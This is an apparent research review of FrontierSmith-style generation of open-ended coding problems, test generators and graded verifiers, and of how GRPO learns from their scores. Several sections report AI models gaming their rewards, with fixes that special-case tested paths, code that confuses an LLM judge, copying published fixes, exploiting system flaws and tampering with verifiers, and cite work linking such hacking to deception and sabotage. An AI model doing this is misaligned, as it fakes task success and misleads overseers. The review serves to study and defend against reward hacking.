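A solver that doesn't know what to do will also try many things. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), a paper on training without answer keys, describes this for hard questions, where correct answers are rare and wrong ones are varied. DiagEvo, the training method in *Learning What to Practice* (2026), uses the same kind of disagreement to estimate difficulty. FrontierSmith's judge compares programs before they run, so a program that could never produce a valid answer counts as a separate strategy, just as a good one does.

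The HardTests result is some evidence that confusion alone doesn't produce varied ideas. If it did, the hardest contest problems should have scored high, but they scored 0.14. However, Sonnet may have found those problems easy, or known the standard solutions from its training data. The share it solved would help show whether this was the case.

A different problem is that solutions from one model may vary less than solutions written by people. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) had each of 24 models write 50 solutions to each of 1,000 contest problems, and compared these with sets of about 25 human solutions. A score estimated the number of distinct solutions in each set, from 1 if all were the same up to the size of the set. The human sets averaged 14.27, while the most varied model, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, averaged 4.84 with about twice as many solutions. Pooling all 24 models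 produced less variety than prompting one model well, because the models tend to prefer the approach that is most popular among people.

Sonnet's ten solutions may therefore look alike because Sonnet habitually takes the same approach, even when the problem allows many good ones. The filter would then drop a good problem. He and colleagues call divergence a necessary but not sufficient sign of open-endedness, but it isn't strictly necessary when all the solutions come from a single model. A better prompt could help. Jangra and Muresan tried several techniques, including asking for a solution unlike the previous ones, and the best one got models to about 70% of human variety.

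The human solutions in that study also show that variety doesn't prove a problem is open-ended. All the problems were closed-ended, but people still solved them in many different ways, since a problem with one right answer can have many correct methods.

The judge adds uncertainty. Jangra and Muresan had six language models rate 100 pairs of solutions and found that the models disagreed mainly about where one algorithm ends and another begins. Scores of 0.42 and 0.14 can be compared if the same judge produced both, but 0.42 isn't meaningful by itself, because a stricter or looser judge could change it a lot. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) proposes a finer scale for solutions to maths problems. A model breaks each solution into a short list of steps, and the measure is how much of the shorter list's logic also appears in the longer one. This scale can record small differences between solutions,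 which FrontierSmith's yes-or-no label can't.

Bugs affect the execution estimate most. A program that crashes, runs out of time or prints unreadable output scores 0. Suppose all ten solutions use the same idea, but eight score 0.5 on every test and two crash on every test. Sixteen of the 45 pairs differ by 0.5 and the rest don't differ, so the estimate is 16 × 0.5 / 45, or 0.18. That is higher than the average for FrontierSmith's problems, even though all ten solutions use the same idea. The agent that writes the tests replaces inputs on which a sampled solution crashes, which should remove many of these zeros, but He and colleagues mention no such rule for timeouts.

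The execution estimate can even be higher for problems with a dominant strategy. If eight solutions share the winning idea and score 0.9, and two others score 0.1, the estimate is 0.28. If the ten solutions use five different ideas that all score 0.5, the estimate is zero. GRPO learns more from the first problem because it needs differences in reward, which is one reason He and colleagues give for wanting varied solutions. But they also set out to remove problems like the first one. A more direct test would be whether the winning strategy changes from one test input to the next. The score vectors contain the information needed for this test, but the average distance does not preserve it.

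### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

Selecting for variety is an older idea, and He and colleagues trace theirs to two algorithms from evolutionary computing, a field in which programs improve designs by repeatedly altering and selecting them. In *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), the designs were controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. The usual approach is to reward robots that finish close to the exit, but in a maze with dead ends near the exit, evolution gets stuck there. Lehman and Stanley ignored the exit and rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new. The novelty of a robot $x$ is its average distance to the $k$ most similar behaviours so far, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$:

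$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

In 39 of 40 runs on the harder maze, this novelty search found a robot that reached the exit. Rewarding closeness to the exit worked in 3 of 40 runs, and selecting robots at random worked in 4.

Two follow-up experiments are relevant to idea divergence. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always be new by wandering to a different spot in the empty space outside. When they defined behaviour as distance from the exit, robots in opposite corners could count as identical, and success fell to 11 of 40 runs. Variety helped only when the maze ruled out pointless differences and the measure of behaviour kept the important ones. The execution estimate has a milder form of the second problem, since it distinguishes programs only by their scores.

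*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, an algorithm that looks for designs that are both varied and good. The user chooses some features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds the best design found so far with those features, for example the fastest robot that is tall and light. The algorithm picks a random design from the grid, alters a copy, and puts the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse design. A slow design therefore stays in the grid until the algorithm finds a faster one for the same cell.

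A grid like this can also organize a collection of problems, which would fill a gap in FrontierSmith. FrontierSmith's idea divergence measures how varied the solutions to one problem are, not how varied the problems are, so a set of 200 problems could score very well on it even if all of them were about network design.

### ACES and the misleading labels

Pourcel, Colas and colleagues applied the grid to programming puzzles with ACES, described in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (2023). A puzzle is a short Python function that returns True for a correct answer. Each of the 21,700 possible cells is a combination of skills from a list of 20, such as recursion or hashing. ACES picks a cell at random, shows a language model three puzzles from nearby cells, and asks for harder puzzles that need the target skills. A solver model then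 attempts each new puzzle 50 times. ACES discards puzzles the solver never solves and, among the rest, prefers those it solves least often. Finally, a model labels the skills the puzzle needs, and these labels determine its cell.

After 6,400 attempts, ACES had filled up to about 700 cells, far more than methods without a target cell. The labels were only roughly right. On 60 puzzles that the researchers labelled themselves, 29% of the skills the model listed were wrong (precision 0.71), and it missed 25% of the correct ones (recall 0.75). Pourcel and colleagues therefore also compared the puzzles using two text-similarity models that ACES hadn't used for selection, and ACES again did better. The equivalent check for FrontierSmith would be to measure its 200 problems with a solver and a judge that weren't used to choose them.

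In an early version of ACES, the generator wrote simple, generic puzzles with descriptions that listed the requested skills, and the labelling model relied on those descriptions. Puzzles with false labels filled rare cells, and ACES then used them as examples for new puzzles, which spread the false descriptions. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of stories about AI systems exploiting their objectives, that this happened in a run that started with only three puzzles. The fix was to generate the description separately, from a puzzle and its solution, with no mention of the target skills.

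Selecting for a label was enough to make the generator fool the labeller, though nobody had trained it to. FrontierSmith also selects for a label when it keeps the 100 problems with the highest judged divergence. Some of them will rank high because the judge overestimated their divergence, perhaps because a comment at the top of a program described an ambitious method that the code didn't use. Such errors should spread less than in ACES, because FrontierSmith draws almost all its seeds from HardTests. Running the programs also gives a second check that doesn't depend on comments.

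### DéjàQ

*DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) used the grid during training. It rewrites grade-school maths word problems while the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trains on them. The grid has eight settings, such as personal life, economics and science. One type of mutation moves a problem to a new setting, another adds an irrelevant sentence, and a third changes the mathematics and has the model work out the new answer. Within each setting, the system keeps problems with high learnability, defined as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model solves the problem. Learnability is highest when the model succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds.

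Before training, the model solved 77.4% of test problems with one extra clause. Training on the original problems lowered this to 63.4%, and choosing among those problems by learnability gave little improvement, at 64.2%. Training with mutations to the setting alone raised the score to 84.1%, and training with all three types of mutation raised it to 83.7%. On a harder set of competition problems, the full system scored 69.6%, compared with 68.0% before training, a difference within the margin of error. As in FrontierSmith's experiment, mutation mattered more than selection, although Röpke and colleagues didn't test mutation without selection.

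Learnability is also closely related to the execution estimate. Take a problem with one test that a program either passes or fails. If five of ten solutions pass, 25 of the 45 pairs are at distance 1 and the rest at distance 0, so the execution estimate is 0.56. DéjàQ estimates learnability from $K$ attempts, of which a share $\hat p$ succeed, as

$$\hat l = \frac{K}{K-1}\, \hat p (1 - \hat p)$$

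which gives 0.28 for the same ten solutions. The execution estimate is exactly twice the learnability estimate, and this holds for any number of solutions and passes. He and colleagues distinguish idea divergence from signals such as the solver's pass rate, which they say reflect the solver and not the problem. That is a fair claim for the judge's estimate. On a pass-or-fail test, though, the execution estimate is just a measure of medium difficulty, and an ordinary closed-ended problem that Sonnet solves half the time would beat every average in the table above. Graded scores weaken the connection without removing it.

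DéjàQ also shows how errors get through a filter based on disagreement. Using GPT-5 mini as a checker, Röpke and colleagues found that 22.2% of the problems were invalid when the untrained model changed only the setting, and 43.7% when it used all three mutations. After training, the rates were 35.7% and 36.6%. Problems with high learnability were less likely to be invalid for the untrained model, so the filter worked, but they were more likely to be invalid for the trained models. The researchers suspect that as the model improves, it becomes harder to generate problems that are new, correct and still challenging, so invalid ones take up more of the grid.

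One of their examples shows how a problem can cause disagreement without being hard. A fog bank starts to cross a city 72 miles wide at 64 miles per 256 minutes, and its speed "decreases uniformly" to half that by the far side. The stated answer of 384 minutes is correct if the speed falls steadily over time. If it falls steadily with distance, the answer is about 399. A model that picks between the two readings at random will match the stated answer half the time, which gives the problem the highest possible learnability.

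*SPARQ* (2025) used a similar method to generate maths problems, and errors among the harder ones didn't reduce the benefit of training on them. But it trained a model to imitate written solutions, whereas in reinforcement learning a wrong answer key rewards wrong answers.

An open-ended problem with an ambiguous rule would mislead the idea divergence filter in the same way, because the solver would in effect write programs for two different problems and the judge would count them as two strategies. Stronger solvers would help with disguised closed-ended problems, since more of their solutions would converge on the best method, but they would help much less with ambiguous problems, where solutions can keep diverging even with a good solver.

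## Who writes the tests and the scorer, and how often are they wrong?

A contest problem comes with tests, each of which pairs an input with its correct output. A mutated problem has no correct output to compare with, so FrontierSmith has to produce new test inputs and a new verifier for every problem. Two agents do this, each a language model that can run programs and revise its work after seeing the results. Both run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also wrote the ten sample solutions to each problem.

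### The two agents

The test agent writes generators rather than individual inputs. For a graph problem, one generator might produce graphs with few edges and another graphs with many. The agent also reads the ten sample solutions, so it can design inputs on which a particular strategy does badly, such as the graph with a distant leaf that gave Kruskal's method a poor result in the spanning tree example. Tests for an open-ended problem have to separate good ideas from mediocre ones, as well as catch the mistakes that closed-ended tests mainly look for, such as failing on an empty list.

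The verifier agent writes a program that turns the goal into a score between 0 and 1. A cost of 80 means little without something to compare it with, and in the method that He and colleagues describe, the comparison is with a baseline solution. If the submission has the value $v$ on a test input and the baseline has the value $b$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \sigma \cdot \frac{v - b}{\max(v, b)}\right)$$

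where $\sigma$ is +1 if higher values are better and −1 if lower values are better.

Suppose lower values are better and the baseline's value is 100. A solution with a value of 80 scores 20/100, or 0.2, and one with a value of 50 scores 0.5. A solution with a value of 100 or more scores 0, the same as a crash. When higher values are better, a value of 125 scores 25/125, or 0.2, and a value of 200 scores 0.5. As long as the values are positive, no solution reaches 1, so among solutions that beat the baseline, a better one always scores higher.

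He et al. write that the baseline can be weak, even a random valid solution. The choice of baseline still has a large effect on scores. Suppose the task is to minimize a number, and a random solution gets 1,000, a simple greedy method gets 100 and the best possible solution gets 90. Against the random baseline, the greedy method scores 0.90 and the best solution 0.91. Against the greedy baseline, the best solution scores 0.1, and every valid solution worse than the greedy one scores the same as a crash.

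The formula also works only with positive values, and He and colleagues suggest adding a constant where necessary, which changes the scores. In the first example, adding 900 to both costs raises the solution's from 80 to 980 and the baseline's from 100 to 1,000, so the score falls from 0.2 to 0.02. This matters little with a single test, because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group. But the final score averages several tests, and a test with a large constant would have little effect on that average.

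### How the agents check each other

The test agent runs the ten sample solutions through the verifier. If a solution crashes or prints output that the verifier can't read, the agent treats the input as invalid and changes it. The verifier agent checks the scores on the test agent's inputs. If they all fall in a narrow band, or contradict the relative quality of the solutions, it treats the scoring program as faulty and rewrites it. The two agents continue until neither finds errors in the other's work. If they don't reach that point within a fixed number of rounds, the system drops the problem.

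This should catch many ordinary bugs, such as a generator that breaks the specified input format. One way it can go wrong is when the solution itself causes the crash, for example by running out of memory on the largest inputs. The solution should then score zero, but the agent changes the input instead, which could remove the hardest tests.

A narrow band of scores may also be correct. If one method beats all the others and most of the solutions use it, their scores should be close together. An agent that keeps rewriting the verifier until the scores spread out can make a closed-ended problem look open-ended. Checking whether the scores rank the solutions correctly also requires knowing which solutions are better. He et al. don't explain where that knowledge comes from, but presumably the model judges the programs by reading them.

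The protocol also never tests the verifier against a dishonest solution, because all ten samples are attempts to solve the problem as stated. If the verifier for "Yae Village", the patrol problem, did not check that Sakura walks only on roads the program has paid for, it would still score ten honest patrols correctly, and neither agent would notice the error. A model in training could then learn to score higher by using roads it hasn't paid for.

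It isn't clear how many problems survive the cross-check. He and colleagues report a 10% success rate, which would leave 40 problems after four rounds of 100 candidates each, not 200. Reaching 200 would take 2,000 candidates. The 10% may count individual attempts rather than problems, but the paper doesn't say. If all 100 candidates survived each round, the cross-check rejected nothing. If only ten did, the second filter, which ranks problems by how much their solutions' scores differ, would have had no effect because the system would have kept all ten.

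### A score that stops rising

The other generated problem printed in the paper, "Concat Factory", shows how a scorer can make an open-ended problem closed-ended. The program receives a list of target strings and has to build each one using two commands, one that creates a string of up to eight letters and one that joins two existing strings. The goal is to minimize the number of commands plus the number of letters typed, so reusing pieces helps. The baseline types out every target in blocks of up to eight letters and reuses nothing.

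In the printed example, the targets are "haha", "ahaha" and "hahahaha", and the baseline has a cost of 20. The sample program creates "ha" and "a", joins "ha" to itself to get "haha", puts "a" in front of that to get "ahaha", and doubles "haha" to get "hahahaha". That takes five commands and three letters, for a cost of 8. Under the formula above, it would score 12/20, or 0.6, and a program with a cost of 7 would score 0.65.

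But this problem scores a program by dividing the baseline's cost by the program's cost, capped at 2, instead of using the formula. The sample program's ratio of 2.5 already earns the maximum, so a cost of 7 would earn no more.

The effect is larger on longer strings. For a single target made of 400 copies of the letter "a", the baseline costs 499. A program can instead type eight letters, double the string five times to reach 256, and join two more pieces to reach 400. This costs 16, for a ratio of about 31. A far worse program that costs 249 also gets the maximum score. Finding the best way to reuse pieces is the open-ended part of the problem, but it adds no reward past the cap. Once every rollout in a group reaches the cap, the model learns nothing from that group.

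The human experts who wrote the FrontierCS problems could set the maximum score by their own reference solution. A model that writes a scorer for a new problem has no such reference, so it has to guess where to cap the score. The simplest fix here would be to remove the cap.

The limits in the statement also allow test cases for which the baseline is not a valid answer. A program may use at most 5,000 commands, and the targets in one test case may total up to 40,000 letters. With 100 targets of 400 letters each, the baseline needs 99 commands per target, or 9,900 in total. If the targets have few pieces in common, there may be no valid answer. A sensible generator would avoid such inputs.

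### Tests for contest problems

He and colleagues give no error rate for FrontierSmith's finished tests and verifiers, but there are measurements for closed-ended problems. FrontierSmith takes its seeds from HardTests, a collection that a separate team built because earlier tests were unreliable. That team's paper, *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, an older collection, are wrong. In CodeContests, another collection, 46% of the programs that pass are correct in principle but too slow for the original contest's tests.

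They give an example of how a slow program can pass. The input is a tree in which every edge has a length, and the program must add up the distances from every node to the root. A naive program walks from each node to the root separately. In a random tree with 100,000 nodes, this takes a few million steps at most, because most nodes are only a few steps from the root. If the tree is one long chain, it takes about five billion. Random tests will almost never include a chain, so the naive program passes.

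To find such cases, He, Choi and colleagues have a language model write several kinds of generator. Some produce random inputs within the permitted ranges. If a problem has only a few possible answers, such as yes and no, the model writes one generator for each answer. For the hardest tests, it describes flawed programs that someone might write, then writes generators for inputs that make those programs fail. Another program checks that every input obeys the rules. Up to eight correct solutions written by people then compute the outputs, and the team keeps a set of tests only if two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

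To check their tests, the team submitted programs to the original contest websites and compared the verdicts with those from their own tests. Precision (the share of accepted programs that are correct) and recall (the share of correct programs that are accepted) were each about 11 percentage points higher than with earlier tests.

This method relies on people for the correct solutions and for the websites' verdicts. Mutation removes both, because no one has solved the new problem and no website can judge it. Although FrontierSmith starts from one of the better-tested collections, it has to work without the solutions and verdicts that made that collection's tests good.

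Adding more tests without such a check can replace one error with another. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the CodeContests team generated extra tests by altering existing inputs. Together with filtering, this cut the share of wrong programs among those that passed from 62% to 4%, not counting slow programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported the opposite error in CodeContests, where 35 of 122 problems had known correct solutions that failed the tests. Some of the altered inputs broke the problem's own rules, for instance by using zero where the problem specified a positive number. Other tests accepted only one output when several were correct.

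*CodeContests+* (2025) measures both errors and reports that a rebuilt set with a quarter as many tests was more accurate than the original. The rebuilt set had over 80% more problems that met the quality standard, and models trained on it with reinforcement learning improved more.

### Wrong fixes in software training data

For software tasks, an agent receives a codebase and a bug description, and tests check whether its fix works. Each task also has a reference fix, so an auditor can run both fixes on new inputs and see where they differ. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this for model training data that developers had released, which included only attempts that had passed the tests.

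In SWE-smith, whose tasks come from inserting bugs into working code, 19.4% of 873 passing fixes behaved differently from the reference on a case that the bug report described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different order of results. After a language model reviewed them, Rajan counted 6.9% as wrong fixes that had passed the tests, and estimates based on further model reviews ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%. The figure was 5.4% for R2E-Gym and 2.3% for Open-SWE-Traces, two other collections, and no person checked any of these verdicts.

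Some of the wrong fixes were clearly written to pass the tests. One skipped its work only for the exact path the test checked. Another recognized the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table.

Weak tests also miss more wrong solutions as models improve. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write wrong fixes for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, and it got at least one past the tests on 22.4% of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same prompt, succeeded on 57.8%. The prompt included part of the reference fix, which a model in training would not see. Without that part, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. Even so, tests that seem adequate when training starts may miss wrong solutions from the trained model.

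Models often fail when asked to repair the tests. Of the 105 repair tests that Rajan could check by running them, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference fix. One had a wrong import path, and another asserted the opposite of what the documentation described. Rajan then had a model judge whether each test blocked the wrong fix it was meant to block. Rajan could check 61 of the judge's positive verdicts by execution, and 30 of those were wrong. The judge reported that seven tasks were repaired, but only one was. In SWEPatchTest, a 2026 benchmark that Rajan cites, only 9.21% of test suites written by language models both accepted correct fixes and rejected incorrect ones.

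These figures are for pass-or-fail tests, which can be checked against a reference fix. A graded verifier has to measure quality as well as get the rules right, and FrontierSmith's verifiers can be checked only against a baseline, so they are probably wrong at least as often.

### What models do with the gaps

Models in training exploit gaps in their verifiers. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, describes an agent that learned to put increasingly complicated code into its messages. The code confused the language model judging the agent, which then passed attempts that should have failed. Adding a check on the messages' style solved the problem.

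DeepSeek (2026) reports that its agents frequently tried to hack their rewards during training. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws in the operating system, and some got answers from a server that distributes software packages. DeepSeek doesn't give a rate for these attempts.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the company's latest models, describes a model that often looked for the published fix when its task was to repair a bug in an old version of a public program. In one case, it installed a newer release and read the corrected code there. The tests passed, and the model received the same reward as for an honest repair.

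Xiaomi starts checking for faulty tests before training. For tasks with a reference fix, the tests must fail without the fix and pass with it, and the outcome must stay the same over eight reruns, which removes tests that pass or fail by luck. A coding agent then attempts each task four times, and an auditing agent reads the task, the tests and all four attempts. The auditing agent works out what a correct solution requires, judges each attempt on that basis, and compares its judgment with the reward. The tests may be too weak if it thinks a passing attempt is wrong, or too strict if it thinks a failing attempt is right.

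A separate "hack agent" then searches for ways to get the reward without doing the work, starting from tricks seen in earlier experiments. Xiaomi fixes the exploits the agent finds, then runs the agent again. The early rounds turned up many exploits that Xiaomi had not seen before, and it repeated the process until the agent could find none in any environment. During training, a grading model checks for cheating, and rollouts confirmed as cheating get a reward of zero before the system compares the rollouts in a group.

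Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training. That is a good result, but Xiaomi's model produces about 25,000 rollouts per training step, so 2% would be around 500 per step, all in environments that the hack agent had failed to break. The figure also leaves out any hacks that the grader missed. To estimate those, a developer needs environments with known hacks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes wrapping an ordinary environment in a layer that contains planted loopholes, so a program can detect with certainty whether an agent used one.

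Other developers use similar defences. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule for command-line tasks under which the reference solution must earn a reward of 1 in all five attempts, and a script that does nothing must earn 0 in all five. An adversarial agent with a list of known hacks then attacks each task, and Reflection AI discards every task the agent beats. The company also moved the verifier out of the agent's environment, because an agent that shares a machine with its verifier can tamper with it.

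Repairing tasks by hand doesn't fully solve the problem either. Repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, another software benchmark, took 404 engineer-hours. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the repaired set and found that 23 still accepted a wrong fix from an attacker given one or two tries.

Much of this doesn't apply to FrontierSmith, since its problems are self-contained and have no codebase or published fix to copy. The rule about doing nothing carries over easily, because an empty answer should score zero. The hack agent also carries over easily, and it would supply the dishonest solutions that the cross-check lacks.

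One method from Rajan's audit of scientific tasks may suit graded verifiers best. Without using a language model, Rajan damaged correct outputs in known ways, for example by adding noise, shuffling rows or replacing numbers with invalid values, and then ran each task's verifier on them. Of 40 verifiers, five accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks to outputs that were missing the other important numbers. An agent told to attack the tasks had finished 61 of them, including four of the five with these faulty verifiers, and had beaten none. For the polyomino problem, the equivalent test would be to take a valid packing, slide one piece on top of another, and check whether the verifier rejects it.

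### Does training on weak tests do harm?

The most careful experiment found that training with weaker tests did little harm to coding ability. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a small model with GRPO on the same 250 short Python exercises. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other's came from a different, stricter set of about 105 per exercise. Zhang used five random seeds and fixed the main analysis before collecting the data. After 400 steps, the copy trained with the stricter tests was ahead by 0.20 percentage points on new exercises, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points.

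The weak tests still rewarded 2,821 programs that the stricter tests rejected, and Zhang confirmed real bugs in about 48% of them. But the rate of false rewards didn't grow after the first steps of training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes, so the model seems to have kept its old errors rather than learned to exploit the tests. Zhang could also predict before training which exercises would produce false rewards, by sampling 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and counting those that passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones.

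He, Choi and colleagues, like the *CodeContests+* team, found that better tests did improve the trained model. Zhang's result may differ because of the tasks. A wrong program for a short exercise usually contains just a slip, but weak tests on a contest problem can reward the wrong algorithm. If a slow method earns full marks, training does not push the model toward a fast one. Zhang's models were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and may not have been able to find cleverer exploits.

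The kind of error seems to matter more than the number of errors. Zhang cites work by Plesner and colleagues in which training tolerated random mistakes in up to 15% of verdicts, because random mistakes average out. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier consistently wrong on arithmetic problems, the results ranged from an early stall in training to collapse. A bug in a scoring program causes consistent errors, because the program makes the same mistake every time a model attempts the problem.

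A bigger worry is that cheating could affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that a model that had learned to hack its reward in the coding environments an AI company uses for its real models went on to misbehave more widely, including through deception and attempted sabotage. Rajan and Zhang both cite this as the reason weak tests matter beyond coding scores.

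Zhang points out an important difference between the two experiments. The buggy programs in Zhang's study read as honest attempts that happened to pass, so they wouldn't look like cheating to the model. The study therefore can't show whether deliberate exploits would have had wider effects. Generated open-ended problems can have both kinds of error. A cap that is too low rewards honest but mediocre work. A verifier that doesn't check a rule rewards a model for breaking it, and if the model's reasoning shows that it knows this, the situation is much closer to what MacDiarmid and colleagues studied.

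Correcting the reward later may not undo the damage. Zhang describes an experiment in which Beigi and colleagues took models that had learned to hack and trained them further with a correct reward. The rate of hacking fell to 3%, but measurements of the models' internal states suggested that they still had the ability to hack.

### When one model family writes everything

Although an OpenAI model writes FrontierSmith's problems, the cross-check between the two agents compares Sonnet's work with Sonnet's work.

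Such a check can find slips, because two runs of the same model rarely make the same typing error, but it can't find a misreading that the runs share. In "Yae Village", visiting a house clears the attacks on it, but the statement doesn't say whether walking through a house on the way to another counts as a visit. If Sonnet always assumed that it does, the verifier and all ten solutions would agree, no program would crash, and the scores would look reasonable. A model in training that read the rule the other way would plan longer patrols than necessary and earn less, even though the statement allows its reading.

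A shared blind spot about strategies is just as hard to detect. The test agent designs inputs to expose weaknesses in the ten solutions it has seen. If Sonnet misses an approach that people would think of, no input will target that approach. The tests may then score it too high or too low, and nothing in the loop would show which.

Reflection AI had the same concern when it generated office tasks, such as writing a report from a set of documents. One model family wrote and judged the tasks, with up to ten rounds of revision, so the company had a different family vote on every task that passed. Only about 42% passed this second check. The rejections don't directly measure shared blind spots, because a second review by the original family might also have rejected many tasks, and some of the rejected tasks may have been fine.

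Using a model from a different family may not be enough if the mistakes are subtle. In an exploratory test, Zhang asked two leading models to judge wrong code that had passed weak tests. They were poor at recognizing their own errors, and even the best judge did much worse on a leading model's errors than on a weaker model's. Zhang couldn't determine whether models are especially lenient towards their own code or whether strong models' mistakes are harder for any judge to detect.

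An exhaustive search on tiny inputs would check the verifier against something other than a model's opinion. With four houses and two days, a program can try every set of roads and patrols and find the least damage. If a submission scores better than that, either the verifier accepts something the rules forbid or the search program implements the rules incorrectly. That program also depends on its author's interpretation of the problem statement, so a person or a different model family would have to write it.

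## What does a graded score teach that pass or fail does not?

GRPO learns only from differences within a group of rollouts, so a hard pass-or-fail task often teaches the model nothing. If the model solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ attempts in a group fail is $(1-p)^G$. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate this for long tasks that agents rarely finish. With a pass rate of 5% and groups of eight, 66% of groups contain no success, and the computing time used on them is wasted. At a pass rate of 1%, the share is 92%. Doubling the group size to 16 helps only a little, leaving 44% of groups without a success at a 5% pass rate.

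These figures assume that every task is equally hard, and they get worse when difficulty varies. Suppose the model solves half the tasks 10% of the time and never solves the others. The average pass rate is still 5%, but 72% of groups of eight contain no passes, and the tasks the model most needs to learn contribute nothing.

### Ranking four failures

Suppose four programs miss the pass mark, but a graded verifier scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.19, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Training makes the fourth program more likely even though it failed.

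Graded scores also help when one rollout succeeds, because they can distinguish between the failures. If one of eight rollouts passes a pass-or-fail test, the success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, whether it was a program that nearly worked or an empty file.

But a graded score can still leave groups empty. With FrontierSmith's formula, $p$ becomes the chance of beating the baseline solution, so a strong baseline may leave groups empty as often as before. A weak baseline avoids this but gives good solutions nearly equal scores, like the greedy method's 0.90 and the best solution's 0.91 in the earlier example.

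### What dividing by the spread does

GRPO partly undoes this squeeze by dividing by the standard deviation. Two rollouts with scores of 0.10 and 0.11 have a mean of 0.105 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so their advantages are −1 and +1. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, give the same advantages, so the model learns which program was better but not by how much. Multiplying every score in a group by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the advantages.

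A single crash is enough to make the other rollouts' advantages nearly equal again. If four rollouts score 0, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, their normalized advantages are −1.73, +0.57, +0.57 and +0.59. The model learns to avoid crashing, but almost nothing about why the program that scored 0.91 beat the greedy ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters much less for pass-or-fail rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation of a group with $k$ passes as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one failure, that is never below 0.33, so the division at most triples a difference. Graded scores have no such limit, and the gap between 0.10 and 0.11 can grow 200-fold.

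This is useful if the gap is real, but many good heuristics search at random until their time runs out, so the same program might score 0.10 on one run and 0.11 on the next. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus random error and shows that the division magnifies the error when the answers are about equally good. Removing the division improved training on noisy graded rewards and made no difference on maths problems with right-or-wrong answers. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in the model's update is inversely proportional to the variance of a task's rewards.

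*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for keeping the division because it automatically adjusts how far the model moves on each task. Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide, gives scores of 0.10 and 0.11 advantages of only −0.005 and +0.005. A hard problem on which every program scores about the same therefore hardly affects the model, even if the small differences are real.

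### When partial credit becomes the goal

Even a small amount of partial credit can ruin training if it rewards the wrong thing. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. An agent earned 10 for finishing a task and 0 for failing, plus a bonus whenever its predictions of what it would see next became more accurate. These bonuses could total at most 0.1 per attempt.

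The agents learned to predict perfectly and stopped finishing tasks. All eleven runs that kept both the bonus and GRPO's division collapsed, across two kinds of environment. Wang named the effect after an old philosophical puzzle about why a creature that dislikes surprise doesn't sit in a dark room.

In a group where every rollout fails, the only differences come from the bonus. If rollout $i$ has a bonus of $\lambda s_i$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus, and nothing else varies, its advantage is

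$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar{s}}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $s$ in the group. The weight cancels, so making the bonus smaller doesn't help. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the success rate ended at 1% or less each time. Removing only the division brought the agents back to the level of those trained without a bonus.

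Among failed attempts, then, training rewards only partial credit. This is fine for an open-ended problem whose score measures exactly what the problem asks for, but dangerous when the credit is for something else, such as tidy formatting or the number of steps taken.

### Ten NP-hard tasks

*NP-Engine* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested graded rewards on ten hand-built tasks, including the travelling salesman problem, graph colouring, knapsack packing and meeting scheduling. Each task has a heuristic solver whose answer serves as the standard for grading. The model reasons in text and gives the answer itself, such as an order in which to visit the cities, instead of writing a program.

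A correctly formatted response earns 1 point. A valid answer adds the ratio of its quality to the heuristic's, and an invalid one subtracts 1.5. If the heuristic finds a tour of length 100 and the model finds one of length 125, the reward is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. A tour that skips a city is invalid, so its reward is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Training begins with small instances and moves on to larger ones.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and tested it on 1,000 new instances, most larger than those in training. Its share of valid answers rose from 29.6% to 93.1%, and its average quality ratio, which counts invalid answers as 0, rose from 14.6% to 46.6%. OpenAI's o3 gave about as many valid answers (91.5%) but had an average quality ratio of 76.9%.

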